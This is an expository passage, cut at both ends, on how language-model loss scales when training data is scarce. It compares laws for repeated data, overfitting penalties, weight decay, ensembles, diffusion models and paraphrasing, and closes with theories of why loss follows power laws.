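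Porian and colleagues described training past the optimum as increasingly common for medium-sized models by 2024, citing Meta's Llama models and Mistral 7B. The practice is still common according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey published in October 2026, which contrasts GPT-3 and Gopher, trained on one or two tokens per parameter, with recent small models trained on far more than 20 to make them cheap to run. The European Commission gives a more extreme example, a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on about 3,800 tokens per parameter. Most of those tokens were repeats, so the Chinchilla equation, which assumes all the text is fresh, would predict too low a loss.

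## How much is repeated data worth?

The European Commission gives the example of a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens for 164 epochs. The Chinchilla equation has a single variable for data, D, which could mean either the distinct tokens or all the tokens processed. If D is the 61 billion distinct tokens, the refitted equation gives a loss of 2.31 nats, the same as after one epoch, which implies that the other 163 epochs had no effect. If D is the 10 trillion tokens processed, it gives 2.11 nats, because it treats repeated tokens as new. The 2020 equations have a similar gap, since none of them contains both the number of distinct tokens and the length of training.

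### Effective data

Muennighoff, Rush and their co-authors (2025) proposed the best-known correction in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, which first appeared in 2023. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens, and varied both the compute and the amount of repetition. For a given amount of compute, training on the same text up to four times gave almost the same loss as training on fresh text once. For example, an 8.7-billion-parameter model's final loss was only 0.5% higher after four epochs of 44 billion tokens than after one epoch of 178 billion. The rule of thumb that four epochs do little harm comes from this result. With much more repetition, the value of extra compute eventually fell to zero.

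Their law replaces D with effective data, the number of fresh tokens that would have lowered the loss as much. Let R be the number of epochs after the first, so R = T/D − 1. They assume that the value of repetition decays exponentially: after R repeats, one more token is worth e^(−R/R*) of a fresh one, where R* is a constant. Adding up the value of all the tokens gives

D_eff = D × [1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))].

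Their fit put R* at about 15.4, which leads to the following values.

| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of D | Effective data as a share of tokens processed | Value of the last epoch, relative to fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 98% | 97% |
| 4 | 3.73 | 93% | 85% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% | 39% |
| 64 | 16.1 | 25% | 2% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose a developer has 10 billion distinct tokens. The data term of the refitted Chinchilla equation predicts that training on them for four epochs gives a loss only 0.007 nats higher than training on 40 billion fresh tokens. The gap grows to 0.027 nats at 16 epochs and 0.065 at 64. For the Commission's model, the 10 trillion tokens processed are equivalent to about 1 trillion fresh ones, which gives a predicted loss of 2.16.

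The constant R* depends on how the models are trained. Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to their own runs and got an R* of 7.8. Fitting it to the public runs from the 2023 study, with fewer exclusions, gave 23.8. The four-epoch rule hardly changes, because four epochs are worth 3.5 times the dataset in fresh data with the first value and 3.8 times with the second. But the ceiling for any number of epochs rises from 8.8 times the dataset to 24.8 times.

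Muennighoff and Rush treated surplus parameters like repeated tokens. Once a model is larger than the compute-optimal size for its distinct tokens, each further parameter counts for less, with a decay constant of 5.3. For 10 billion distinct tokens, the rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a model of 500 million parameters. A model with 5 billion parameters would count as one with only 2.7 billion. The law therefore favours using extra compute to train a smaller model for more epochs.

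That advice probably rests on poorly fitted constants. The 2023 team took its constants for fresh data from the Chinchilla runs, and they explained only 71% of the variation in loss among the team's own single-epoch runs. Lovelace and colleagues refitted them to the single-epoch runs and explained 99%. The decay constant for surplus parameters then rose from 5.3 to about 3,300, which in effect removes the correction for them. With this change, the advice reversed to favour larger models and fewer epochs.

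The law also can't represent harm from repetition. Effective data never shrinks as epochs are added, so the predicted loss can flatten but can't rise. Muennighoff and Rush excluded most overfitted runs from their fit, so the 182 runs they used included few examples of rising loss.

### A small part repeated many times

The 2023 experiments repeated a whole dataset evenly, but real collections often repeat some passages far more than others. Developers may fail to remove every duplicate, or deliberately show a model good sources such as Wikipedia several times. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues at Anthropic studied this case in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022). They trained every model on 100 billion tokens. In the main experiment, 90% of these were unique and the other 10% were copies of a much smaller sample.

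The damage was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data appeared about 100 times, predicting new text nearly as badly as a model with 340 million. Losing a tenth of the data would do far less harm. By the refitted Chinchilla equation, cutting 100 billion fresh tokens to 90 billion raises the loss by less than 0.01 nats.

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorising the copies used up much of the model's capacity. By their rough figures, an 800-million-parameter model has a loss of 2.0 nats, and a model half that size has a loss of 2.2. If the larger model uses half its capacity to memorise the copies, its loss on them falls to 0 while its loss on everything else rises to 2.2. When copies make up 10% of the training data, the average loss is 0.9 × 2.2 = 1.98, slightly below 2.0, so training can favour memorisation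 even though it makes the model worse on new text. The model can't memorise a large sample that appears only a few times, and memorising a tiny sample that appears thousands of times takes little capacity.

This account fits both the timing of the damage, which peaked as the loss on the repeated text approached zero, and the effect of model size. With 1,220 repeats, models with 10 million to 100 million parameters did as badly as models about half their size, but a model with a billion parameters was less affected. With 122 repeats, models with around a billion parameters were the most affected. When copies made up 90% of the training tokens, the held-out loss of some models fell, rose and then fell again during a single run, a pattern called double descent. When copies made up half of the tokens, the rise became a long plateau.

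Repetition damaged copying much more than overall performance. To test copying, the team measured the loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel pasted 11 times in a row. With 3% of the training tokens repeated at the most harmful frequency, models did as badly on this test as models a third of their size, while their overall loss matched that of models only about 13% smaller. At the last three appearances of "Potters", a one-layer model trained on unique text assigned "ters" a probability above 97% after "Pot", while the model trained with repeats assigned it less than 4%. The team also found damage to induction heads, pairs of attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it.

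These results are consistent with the four-epoch rule, because four passes through billions of tokens differ from 100 passes through a small sample. One extrapolation from them does conflict with the rule, as it suggests that even two repeats would significantly harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But Hernandez and colleagues fixed training at 100 billion tokens, and they expected less damage in the longer runs that such models receive. The 2023 experiments, which went up to 9 billion parameters, also found almost no harm from four epochs. The extrapolation is therefore weak evidence against moderate repetition of a whole dataset.

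### When more epochs raise the loss

Lovelace and colleagues tried to measure the harm that the effective-data law leaves out. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens of filtered web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla equation to the single-epoch runs, then used it to predict the loss of the multi-epoch runs as if every repeated token were fresh. They took the difference between the actual and predicted loss as the harm from repetition.

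The simplest version of their law has one new constant, P:

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β + P × R × N/D.

The third term contains all the tokens processed, so repeated text keeps reducing it. The last term is the overfitting penalty, which is zero in the first epoch and then grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per distinct token. A version with four constants fitted better. In their standard setup, its penalty is proportional to

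R^1.68 × N^1.35 / D^0.85.

Doubling the number of repeats multiplies this penalty by 3.2, and doubling the model's size multiplies it by 2.5. Doubling the amount of distinct text divides it by 1.8.

Their constants give these losses for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million distinct tokens. The last column uses ten times the standard weight decay.

| Epochs | Overfitting penalty, standard weight decay | Loss, standard weight decay | Loss, strong weight decay |
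|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 3.55 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| 16 | 0.49 | 3.41 | 3.18 |

With standard weight decay, the loss is lowest at about eight epochs. A model twice as large reaches its lowest loss after about five epochs, and after 16 its loss is 4.04, higher than the 3.78 it would have had after one. The four-epoch rule still holds when text is less scarce. If the 250-million-parameter model had 1.25 billion distinct tokens, it would process 20 tokens per parameter over four epochs, and the penalty would be only 0.007 nats.

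The effective-data law explained 58% of the variation in loss among the multi-epoch runs. The law with one new constant explained 95%, and the law with four explained 99%. On the public runs from the 2023 study, which used different text and a different model design, the same three laws explained 84%, 94% and 96%. The new laws still fit better outside the team's own experiments, but by a smaller margin. The penalty on the 2023 runs also grew almost in proportion to the number of repeats, so the exponent of 1.68 isn't universal. Switching to a collection of educational web pages changed P by only 5%.

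The team also tested whether the law gives good advice. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations to spend, each law recommends a different run:

| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

The run chosen with the overfitting penalty had the lowest loss, 0.09 nats below the next one. In two other comparisons with less compute, the same law also gave the best run, though the margin was small in one of them. But larger models don't remove the shortage of data. With 250 million distinct tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ operations changed the recommendation from a model with 700 million parameters trained for five epochs to one with 3 billion parameters trained for two. Perplexity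 went from 22.9 to 23.1, so the extra compute didn't help under standard weight decay.

All these runs used the same learning rate and batch size, whatever the model size or number of epochs. Tuning them might have changed where the loss began to rise. The largest models in the fit had about a billion parameters, and none trained for more than 16 epochs, so applying the exponents to a modern large model is a long extrapolation.

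### Distinct examples and processed examples

Bryant and Liu separate the two meanings of D in a different way. Their law is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h),

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

The three parts of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. The number of tokens processed, T, appears only in the second part, and the number of distinct tokens, D, only in the third. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible answer the same probability.

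When h is small, h/(1 + h) is almost equal to h, and the law becomes the Chinchilla equation plus an overfitting term. When h is very large, the loss approaches L₀. The Chinchilla equation instead predicts a loss that grows without limit as the dataset shrinks to nothing.

More epochs reduce the second part of h and leave the other two alone. The loss therefore keeps falling with further training, but it levels off at a value set by N and D. Model size works differently, because a larger N shrinks the first part and enlarges the third. For a given dataset there is a best size,

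N = [αa × D^δ / (γc)]^(1/(α+γ)),

beyond which the loss rises even with unlimited training. With the constants fitted to the 2023 runs, the best size for 1 billion distinct tokens is about 700 million parameters, and the loss levels off at 3.00 nats. A model ten times larger would level off at 3.93. The range of uncertainty for the overfitting constant runs from about a quarter of the fitted value to a third above it, so the best size is only a rough estimate.

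Bryant and Liu tested the law on four families of networks that they trained themselves:

- simple networks that classify handwritten digits;
- deeper image networks that sort photographs into 100 categories;
- networks that predict the pressure of a fluid flowing through a porous material;
- transformers trained on short children's stories.

They also fitted it to five published collections of language-model runs, including the Chinchilla measurements, the 2023 runs on repeated text and the runs of Porian and colleagues. For each of the nine datasets, they held back about a tenth of the runs and tried to predict them, once holding back the runs that used the most compute and once those with the most distinct data. In 16 of the 18 tests, their law had a lower error than all five alternatives, which included the Chinchilla and effective-data laws. Its error was typically about two-thirds that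 of the best alternative.

On the 2023 runs, this law's typical error for the models trained with the most compute was 6%, compared with 8% for the effective-data law. But one of its two failures was on the children's stories, the only new language experiment, which used heavy repetition. There its error for the runs with the most compute was about 18%, compared with 8% for the effective-data law. The comparison didn't include the law of Lovelace and colleagues, so the two newer laws haven't been tested directly against each other.

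Because D and T are separate, a developer can compare the price of new data with the price of further training. In one example with a fixed budget, the best plan goes from about 3 epochs to 1,250 when the price of data rises a thousandfold, from that of web text to that of expert labels. Bryant and Liu chose the overfitting constants for this example rather than fitting them to any runs. The result also depends on the assumption that an extra epoch never hurts, which experiments by Lovelace and colleagues contradict for ordinary training recipes.

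### Does the curve flatten or turn upward?

All three laws have been fitted to the public 2023 runs, so their predictions can be compared directly. The losses below are predictions for a model with 700 million parameters and 1 billion distinct tokens. The first two columns use constants from Lovelace and colleagues, whose fits included runs of up to 64 epochs. Bryant and Liu included some runs of thousands of epochs.

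| Epochs | Effective data | Overfitting penalty (Lovelace and colleagues) | Separate D and T (Bryant and Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.13 | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| 4 | 3.42 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| 16 | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.08 |
| 64 | 2.89 | 3.09 | 3.02 |
| Unlimited | 2.87 | Rises without limit | 3.00 |

The first two laws predict almost identical losses up to 16 epochs, then separate. Under the law with an overfitting penalty, loss reaches a minimum of 3.00 nats at about 30 epochs and rises with further training. Under Bryant and Liu's law, it levels off at the same 3.00 nats. The two newer laws therefore give the same best loss for this model and text, more than 0.1 nats above the effective-data law's limit.

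Part of that disagreement comes from how the teams measure loss. Lovelace and colleagues recorded the loss at the end of each run, with no early stopping, so their results include any damage from late training. Bryant and Liu define the loss as the lowest held-out value reached during a run, which further training can hardly make worse. However, they used this definition only for the digit networks and recorded the final loss for the other three families. Early stopping is an imperfect remedy for late damage, because a run planned for 64 epochs but stopped at 30 still has a high learning rate when it stops.

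Regularisation, the general name for methods such as weight decay that limit overfitting, explains much of the remaining difference. With the standard weight decay of 0.1, the loss of the 250-million-parameter model above began to rise after eight epochs, but with a weight decay of 1.0 it was still almost flat at 16. The effective-data law also fits better with the stronger weight decay, explaining 95% of the variation among multi-epoch runs instead of 58%. Over this range, then, the loss roughly flattens when regularisation is strong, but it can be expected to rise when a large model trains on little text with ordinary settings. Strong weight decay raises the loss when fresh text is plentiful, and it is only one of several ways to use extra compute when data is scarce. Others include training ensembles of models and paraphrasing the text.

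## Can extra compute make up for missing data?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that the compute used to train language models grows fourfold each year, while the text on the web grows by 3%. To study the case where a developer can get more compute but no new text, they fixed a small dataset, removed any limit on compute, and looked for the training recipe with the lowest loss.

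### Stronger weight decay

The dataset was 200 million tokens of web text, which would suit a model of 10 million parameters by the Chinchilla rule. The models trained on it had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Under the usual recipe, extra compute soon stopped helping. The loss of a 300-million-parameter model rose when it trained for too many epochs. Increasing the parameter count tenfold lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, even with the learning rate and number of epochs tuned for each size. The largest model did worse than one with 600 million parameters. The best loss under this recipe was 3.75.

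The team then tuned weight decay as well, and the best values were far above the usual 0.1.

| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss, which followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is in billions. The constant, 3.43, estimates the loss of an infinitely large model trained with this recipe on this text. It isn't the irreducible loss of language, because more text would lower it.

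Strong weight decay makes results worse when compute is modest. Lovelace and colleagues calculated that, with 250 million distinct tokens, it helps only above about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Beyond that point the benefit grows quickly. Doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ operations brought no improvement under standard weight decay, but with ten times the weight decay it cut perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3.

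### Ensembles

An ensemble is a group of models that make predictions together. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different data order, and averaged their scores for each possible next token. As they added models, the ensemble's loss approached a limit, and the gap to that limit shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the number of models. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each had a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

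One theory of why ensembles help is that a single model learns only some of the features useful for prediction, while separately trained models learn different ones. The best settings for ensembles fit this theory. Each member trains for about twice as many epochs as a model used alone, with half the weight decay. Each member overfits more as a result, but the ensemble does better.

| Recipe, with 200 million tokens | Loss | Status |
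|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe | 3.75 | Best run |
| Tuned weight decay, infinitely large model | 3.43 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many models of 300 million parameters | 3.27 | Extrapolated |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models | 3.17 | Extrapolated |

To estimate the last figure, the team fitted a power law in the number of members at each of four model sizes, then fitted another power law to the four limits. Errors can build up over two rounds of extrapolation from so few points.

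They expressed the gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the usual recipe would need to reach the same loss. The extrapolated loss limits of 3.43 and 3.17 correspond to data efficiencies of 2.29 and 5.17. The models they trained give more reliable figures of 2.09 for the best single model and 3.75 for an ensemble of five. Because the usual recipe already repeats its text, these figures don't measure how much a repeated token is worth compared with a fresh one.

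A compute-optimal single pass over 200 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. Training the 1.4-billion-parameter model for eight epochs takes about 1,100 times as much compute, and training the ensemble of five takes roughly 11,000 times as much.

Running an ensemble also takes a lot of compute, but distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's output, can remove most of that. The team had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter student on a mixture of this and the real text. The student's loss was 3.36, close to the ensemble's 3.32 and well below the 3.57 of the best ordinary model of its size. A student could even outperform a single teacher of the same size, as long as the real text stayed in the mixture.

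A test on mathematical text suggests that these methods can help larger models. Kim and colleagues continued training Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. An ensemble of eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for one copy trained on 73 billion. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of ensembling, because the single copy used another team's default settings, and reducing the batch size alone had raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5% when training on the smaller dataset.

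Another approach uses more compute without adding parameters. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that, in experiments on 10 to 100 million words, ordinary transformers eventually got worse as they grew, but passing the text through the same layers repeatedly allowed further gains from the same data. A public contest, Slowrun, now fixes the dataset at 100 million tokens and sets essentially no limit on compute. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes heavy regularisation and ensembling as still useful in this setting, well past the point where ordinary training overfits.

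### Do diffusion models learn more from the same text?

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. A masked diffusion model instead learns to fill in a random share of the tokens in a passage, using the text on both sides of each gap. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the same passage provides many exercises.

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 diffusion models on 25 to 100 million distinct tokens. With 100 million, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 epochs, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. Fitting the effective-data formula gave a repetition constant, R*, of about 31 for autoregressive models and 494 for diffusion models. However, diffusion models do much worse when compute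 is low, and the compute they need to catch up grows as D^2.17, where D is the number of distinct tokens, so ten times the text requires about 150 times the compute.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found a similar crossover in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion distinct tokens did about as well on benchmarks as an autoregressive model trained on 1.5 billion. They estimated that diffusion models need over 100 times the training compute to reach their best performance. They also found autoregressive models could keep improving on multiple-choice tests after their held-out loss started rising. The models had become overconfident, which raises the loss, but they were still getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

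Both studies used the standard weight decay of 0.1, which is too weak for autoregressive models on heavily repeated text. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested other explanations by training models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. These were the average scores on six tests:

| Model | Average accuracy |
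|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 46.8% |
| Autoregressive, with diffusion-style masking of its input | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Autoregressive, weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Autoregressive, 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Random masking accounted for almost all of diffusion's advantage, and ordinary regularisation worked even better. Prabhudesai and colleagues had found that masking tokens or dropping attention connections didn't help autoregressive models. They attributed diffusion's success to learning to predict tokens in many orders, and an autoregressive model trained on 16 different orderings came close to diffusion's performance.

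A direct test appeared in June 2026. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* compares both kinds of model at both strengths of weight decay. With 257 million parameters and 100 million distinct tokens, the losses were:

| | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead of 0.28 nats disappeared. The remaining difference doesn't prove that diffusion is worse, because the diffusion model's reported loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, and it used a weight decay tuned for the autoregressive model. Results were similar at two other model sizes, up to 664 million parameters. This is good evidence that weak regularisation caused most of the reported gap, although the test didn't cover the billions of tokens used in some of Ni and colleagues' runs.

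Masking can still help a little. The June study added a second term to the autoregressive loss, computed on a randomly masked copy of the same text:

total loss = loss on clean text + λ × loss on masked text,

where λ sets the weight of the second term. On top of strong weight decay, this lowered the held-out loss by 0.006 nats for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. The improvement was worth about 1.3 times as much distinct text. To estimate this, the team needed a law for the best loss that strong weight decay can reach, and fitted

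L = E + [A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ).

Here ρ controls how sharply the bottleneck changes from parameters to data. When the team fitted the law to runs with up to 300 million tokens, the law's typical error at 400 million tokens was 0.006 nats, compared with 0.031 nats for the additive Chinchilla equation.

### Paraphrasing the text

A developer can also use compute to turn existing text into new text. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite each document in a 200-million-token dataset up to 32 times in the style of Wikipedia. Mixing the rewrites with the real text lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model from 3.55 to 3.41, a data efficiency of 1.48. More rewrites seemed unlikely to add much. Joining each document and its rewrites into one long document raised the data efficiency to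 1.64. Splitting documents into parts and inserting generated explanations of how one part leads to the next raised it to 1.80. These gains added to those from ensembling.

Llama had learned from far more than 200 million tokens, so some of the benefit may come from knowledge outside the dataset. Kim and colleagues argue that outside knowledge can't explain the whole benefit, but they didn't train a generator from scratch on the same text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) offers some indirect support for their argument. For most prompts, making the generator larger than 1 billion parameters brought almost no further gain, while the choice of prompt mattered a lot. Teaching formats worked better than plain paraphrases. Original web text was still necessary for common sense and variety.

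### What is a derived token worth?

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, describe both repetition and paraphrasing with one equation, the compute-data law. They trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion fresh tokens, plus up to 120 billion derived tokens. The derived tokens were either repeats of the fresh data or paraphrases written by a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate and weight decay. The project took over 250,000 GPU-hours.

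The law is the Chinchilla equation with a larger data term:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D + ηD′)^β.

D′ is the number of derived tokens, and η is the value of each one relative to a fresh token. If η is 1, derived text is as good as fresh text, and if η is 0, it is worthless. For each run, the team found the η that reproduced the measured loss.

They found that η falls as derived tokens accumulate, so that the total benefit, ηD′, levels off. With r = D′/D, they described this by

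η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*)).

For repetition, r is the number of epochs after the first, and the formula is the same as the effective-data formula. All possible derived tokens together are worth at most R* times the original dataset. The older formula treats R* as a constant.

Qin and colleagues let the ceiling vary:

R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ.

For repetition, ρ is −0.42 and σ is −0.41 (this ρ has nothing to do with the one in the June law). For paraphrasing they are −1.52 and −1.30. The ceiling therefore falls as tokens per parameter increase, and it also falls as the model grows at a fixed ratio. In tests on runs left out of the fit, a constant ceiling gave errors about 40% larger. The fitted constants give these ceilings at 20 tokens per parameter:

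| Parameters | Fresh tokens | R* for repetition | R* for paraphrasing | Within the range of models trained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 14 | 35 | Yes |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 8.3 | 7.4 | Yes |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 2.1 | 0.09 | No |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 0.03 | No |

The ceiling on repetition falls further down the table because those models also have more text. Multiplying out the formula gives R* proportional to D^−0.42 × N^0.01, so for a fixed dataset the ceiling hardly depends on model size. This fits the earlier finding that larger models stop overfitting when weight decay is well tuned.

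### Compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound runs

The law divides training into three regimes, which can be illustrated by a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion fresh tokens.

| Training data | Loss |
|---|---|
| One epoch | 2.71 |
| Four epochs | 2.44 |
| Unlimited epochs | 2.36 |
| Unlimited fresh text | 2.02 |

While the loss is between 2.71 and 2.36, the run is compute-bound, because more epochs still lower the loss. At 2.36 the run becomes data-bound, and only fresh text can lower the loss further. At 2.02 it is model-bound and can improve only with a larger model. These labels take the model's size as given, so they don't always match the definition of a bottleneck by marginal returns. For example, a compute-bound run might gain even more from extra parameters than from more epochs.

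The compute-bound range narrows as model and data grow together. It is 0.34 nats in this example, but only 0.13 nats for 3 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens with the same constants.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The law's typical error on runs that repeat data is about 3.5%, or 0.09 nats here, which is slightly more than the predicted gap between four epochs and unlimited epochs. When the team fitted the law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict results for models of up to 600 million, the typical error was about 8%. Dropping 15 of the 356 runs as outliers changed the data exponent, β, from 0.30 to 0.44.

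### Repetition or paraphrasing?

At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrasing had a clearly higher ceiling than repetition for models below about 50 million parameters, while repetition's was clearly higher for models above about 190 million. For the 600-million-parameter model, repetition had the higher ceiling above roughly 8 tokens per parameter, and below that the two were too close to tell apart. These comparisons are all within the range of models trained.

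The best-known recommendations from Qin and colleagues are extrapolated from models with at most 600 million parameters. They advise training for four epochs only when a model has around 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, and for fewer epochs with larger models or datasets. They also conclude that paraphrasing becomes ineffective at 7 billion parameters, or at 80 tokens per parameter in large models. These model sizes are 5 to more than 10 times larger than the largest they trained. The recommended number of epochs is meant to reach 90% of the ceiling, but for 3 billion parameters the published constants give a number closer to six than four.

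Whether paraphrasing helps also depends on how the experiment used it. In the paraphrasing runs, models made a single pass over a mixture of originals and paraphrases. In the 2026 megadoc experiments, models also trained on the real text repeatedly, and the team tuned the proportions of real and rewritten text. Paraphrases may therefore be useful in addition to repetition but a poor replacement for it. Qin and colleagues say they haven't tested such combinations.

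### Low ceilings and better recipes

Differences in the amount of text explain much of the apparent conflict between a repetition ceiling of 2 or 4 and Kim and colleagues' large gains from a fixed dataset. For 300 million parameters and 200 million tokens, the compute-data law gives a ceiling of about 22. Kim and colleagues used very little text relative to model size, and the law also predicts that extra compute is valuable in that setting.

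The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. Weak regularisation can't explain the low values, since Qin and colleagues tried weight decay of up to 1.6. But they didn't train ensembles, which lowered Kim and colleagues' estimated loss limit from 3.43 to 3.17 on the same 200 million tokens.

The two teams differ more on what happens as datasets grow. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that the loss limits of all their recipes fell at nearly the same rate. If that continued, the fivefold gain in data efficiency would hold for datasets of any size. Under the compute-data law, repetition loses value as the dataset grows. Both could be right, because the fivefold gain is relative to the usual recipe and assumes that models can grow without limit, which would keep text scarce relative to model size. Scaling up the best single model in the same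 proportions to 10 trillion tokens would mean training a 70-trillion-parameter model for eight epochs, or about 3 × 10²⁸ operations.

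## Why does loss follow power laws, and why does it level off?

Kaplan and colleagues measured their laws without a theory to explain them. Most later explanations start from the data. Text contains many patterns, from common ones that help with almost every sentence to rare ones that hardly ever matter. A network with more parameters, text or training learns rarer patterns. Some newer theories instead trace the exponents to the way a network stores words and turns scores into probabilities. The explanation for levelling off is simpler and applies to many kinds of network.

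### How loss approaches a limit

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of scaling. When a small model trains on more data, its loss approaches the lowest value a model of that size can reach, and the remaining gap shrinks as 1/D, where D is the amount of data (variance-limited scaling). When the model is so large that only the data matter, the loss falls as 1/D^α, where α is usually between 0 and 1 (resolution-limited scaling). Loss scales with model size in the same two ways.

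| | More data | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| The other resource is fixed and much scarcer (variance-limited) | Gap to the limit shrinks as 1/D | Gap to the limit shrinks as 1/width |
| The other resource is far more plentiful (resolution-limited) | Loss falls as 1/D^α | Loss falls as 1/N^α |

The 1/D comes from the sampling argument that Kaplan and colleagues had used for their joint equation. The gradient computed from a limited dataset has a typical error proportional to 1/√D. This error can go in either direction, so the part of its effect on the loss that is proportional to the error averages out across possible datasets, leaving a part proportional to the error squared, or 1/D. A similar argument applies to width, because the random differences between trained networks have a variance that shrinks as 1/width. At a fixed depth, N grows as the square of the width, so the extra loss from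 limited width shrinks only as 1/√N.

The argument assumes little more than that the loss approaches a smooth limit, so the exponent should be 1 for any data and any network design. Bahri and colleagues tested this by training models of about 1,000 parameters on much larger datasets, and very wide networks on about 100 examples. The exponents were close to 1 for every combination of dataset, network and loss function they tried. All of these networks were far smaller than a language model.

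In the joint equation of 2020, the benefit of extra text therefore disappears quickly once model size is the bottleneck. In the Chinchilla equation, by contrast, the data term falls with an exponent of about 0.37 however small the model is, which may be one reason the equation fits poorly when data and parameters are far out of balance. But the amount of data, D, is also the length of training in this equation, while the sampling argument is about models that have finished training on a fixed dataset.

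Both exponents can appear in the same model. *Scaling and Renormalization in High-Dimensional Regression*, a theoretical study of linear models, finds that the bottleneck always has the resolution-limited exponent and the other resources have the variance-limited one. Theorists understand the variance-limited case best, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024). There are several competing explanations for the resolution-limited exponent, which determines how quickly loss falls as the scarce resource grows.

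### Dividing up the data manifold

A photograph may contain a million numbers, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as the lighting or the position of an object. In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) suggest that a network maps its data onto a surface with a small number of dimensions, d. This surface is called the data manifold, and d is its intrinsic dimension. The network then uses its parameters to divide the manifold into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each one.

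The exponent follows in four steps:

1. Divide the manifold into N cubes with sides of length s. In d dimensions, N = 1/s^d.
2. In each cube, approximate the correct answer by a linear function. If the answer varies smoothly, the error is proportional to s². Linear pieces are a natural choice because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero below a threshold and rise in a straight line above it.
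3. The reducible loss is proportional to the square of the error, and therefore to s⁴. This is true of both squared error and cross-entropy.
4. Since s = 1/N^(1/d), the reducible loss is proportional to 1/N^(4/d).

So α is about 4/d. Halving s cuts the reducible loss by a factor of 16 but takes 2^d times as many parameters, which is 16 times as many when d = 4 and 9 × 10¹⁵ times as many when d = 53. This would explain why power laws hold over wide ranges of model size when d is large. Bahri and colleagues apply the same argument to data. The distance from a new example to the nearest training example shrinks as 1/D^(1/d), so the exponent for data should also be about 4/d.

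To test the theory, Sharma and Kaplan measured d independently. They took the list of numbers that a trained network computes for each of many inputs, and compared each list's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the nearest in two dimensions, but only 1.014 times as far in 50.

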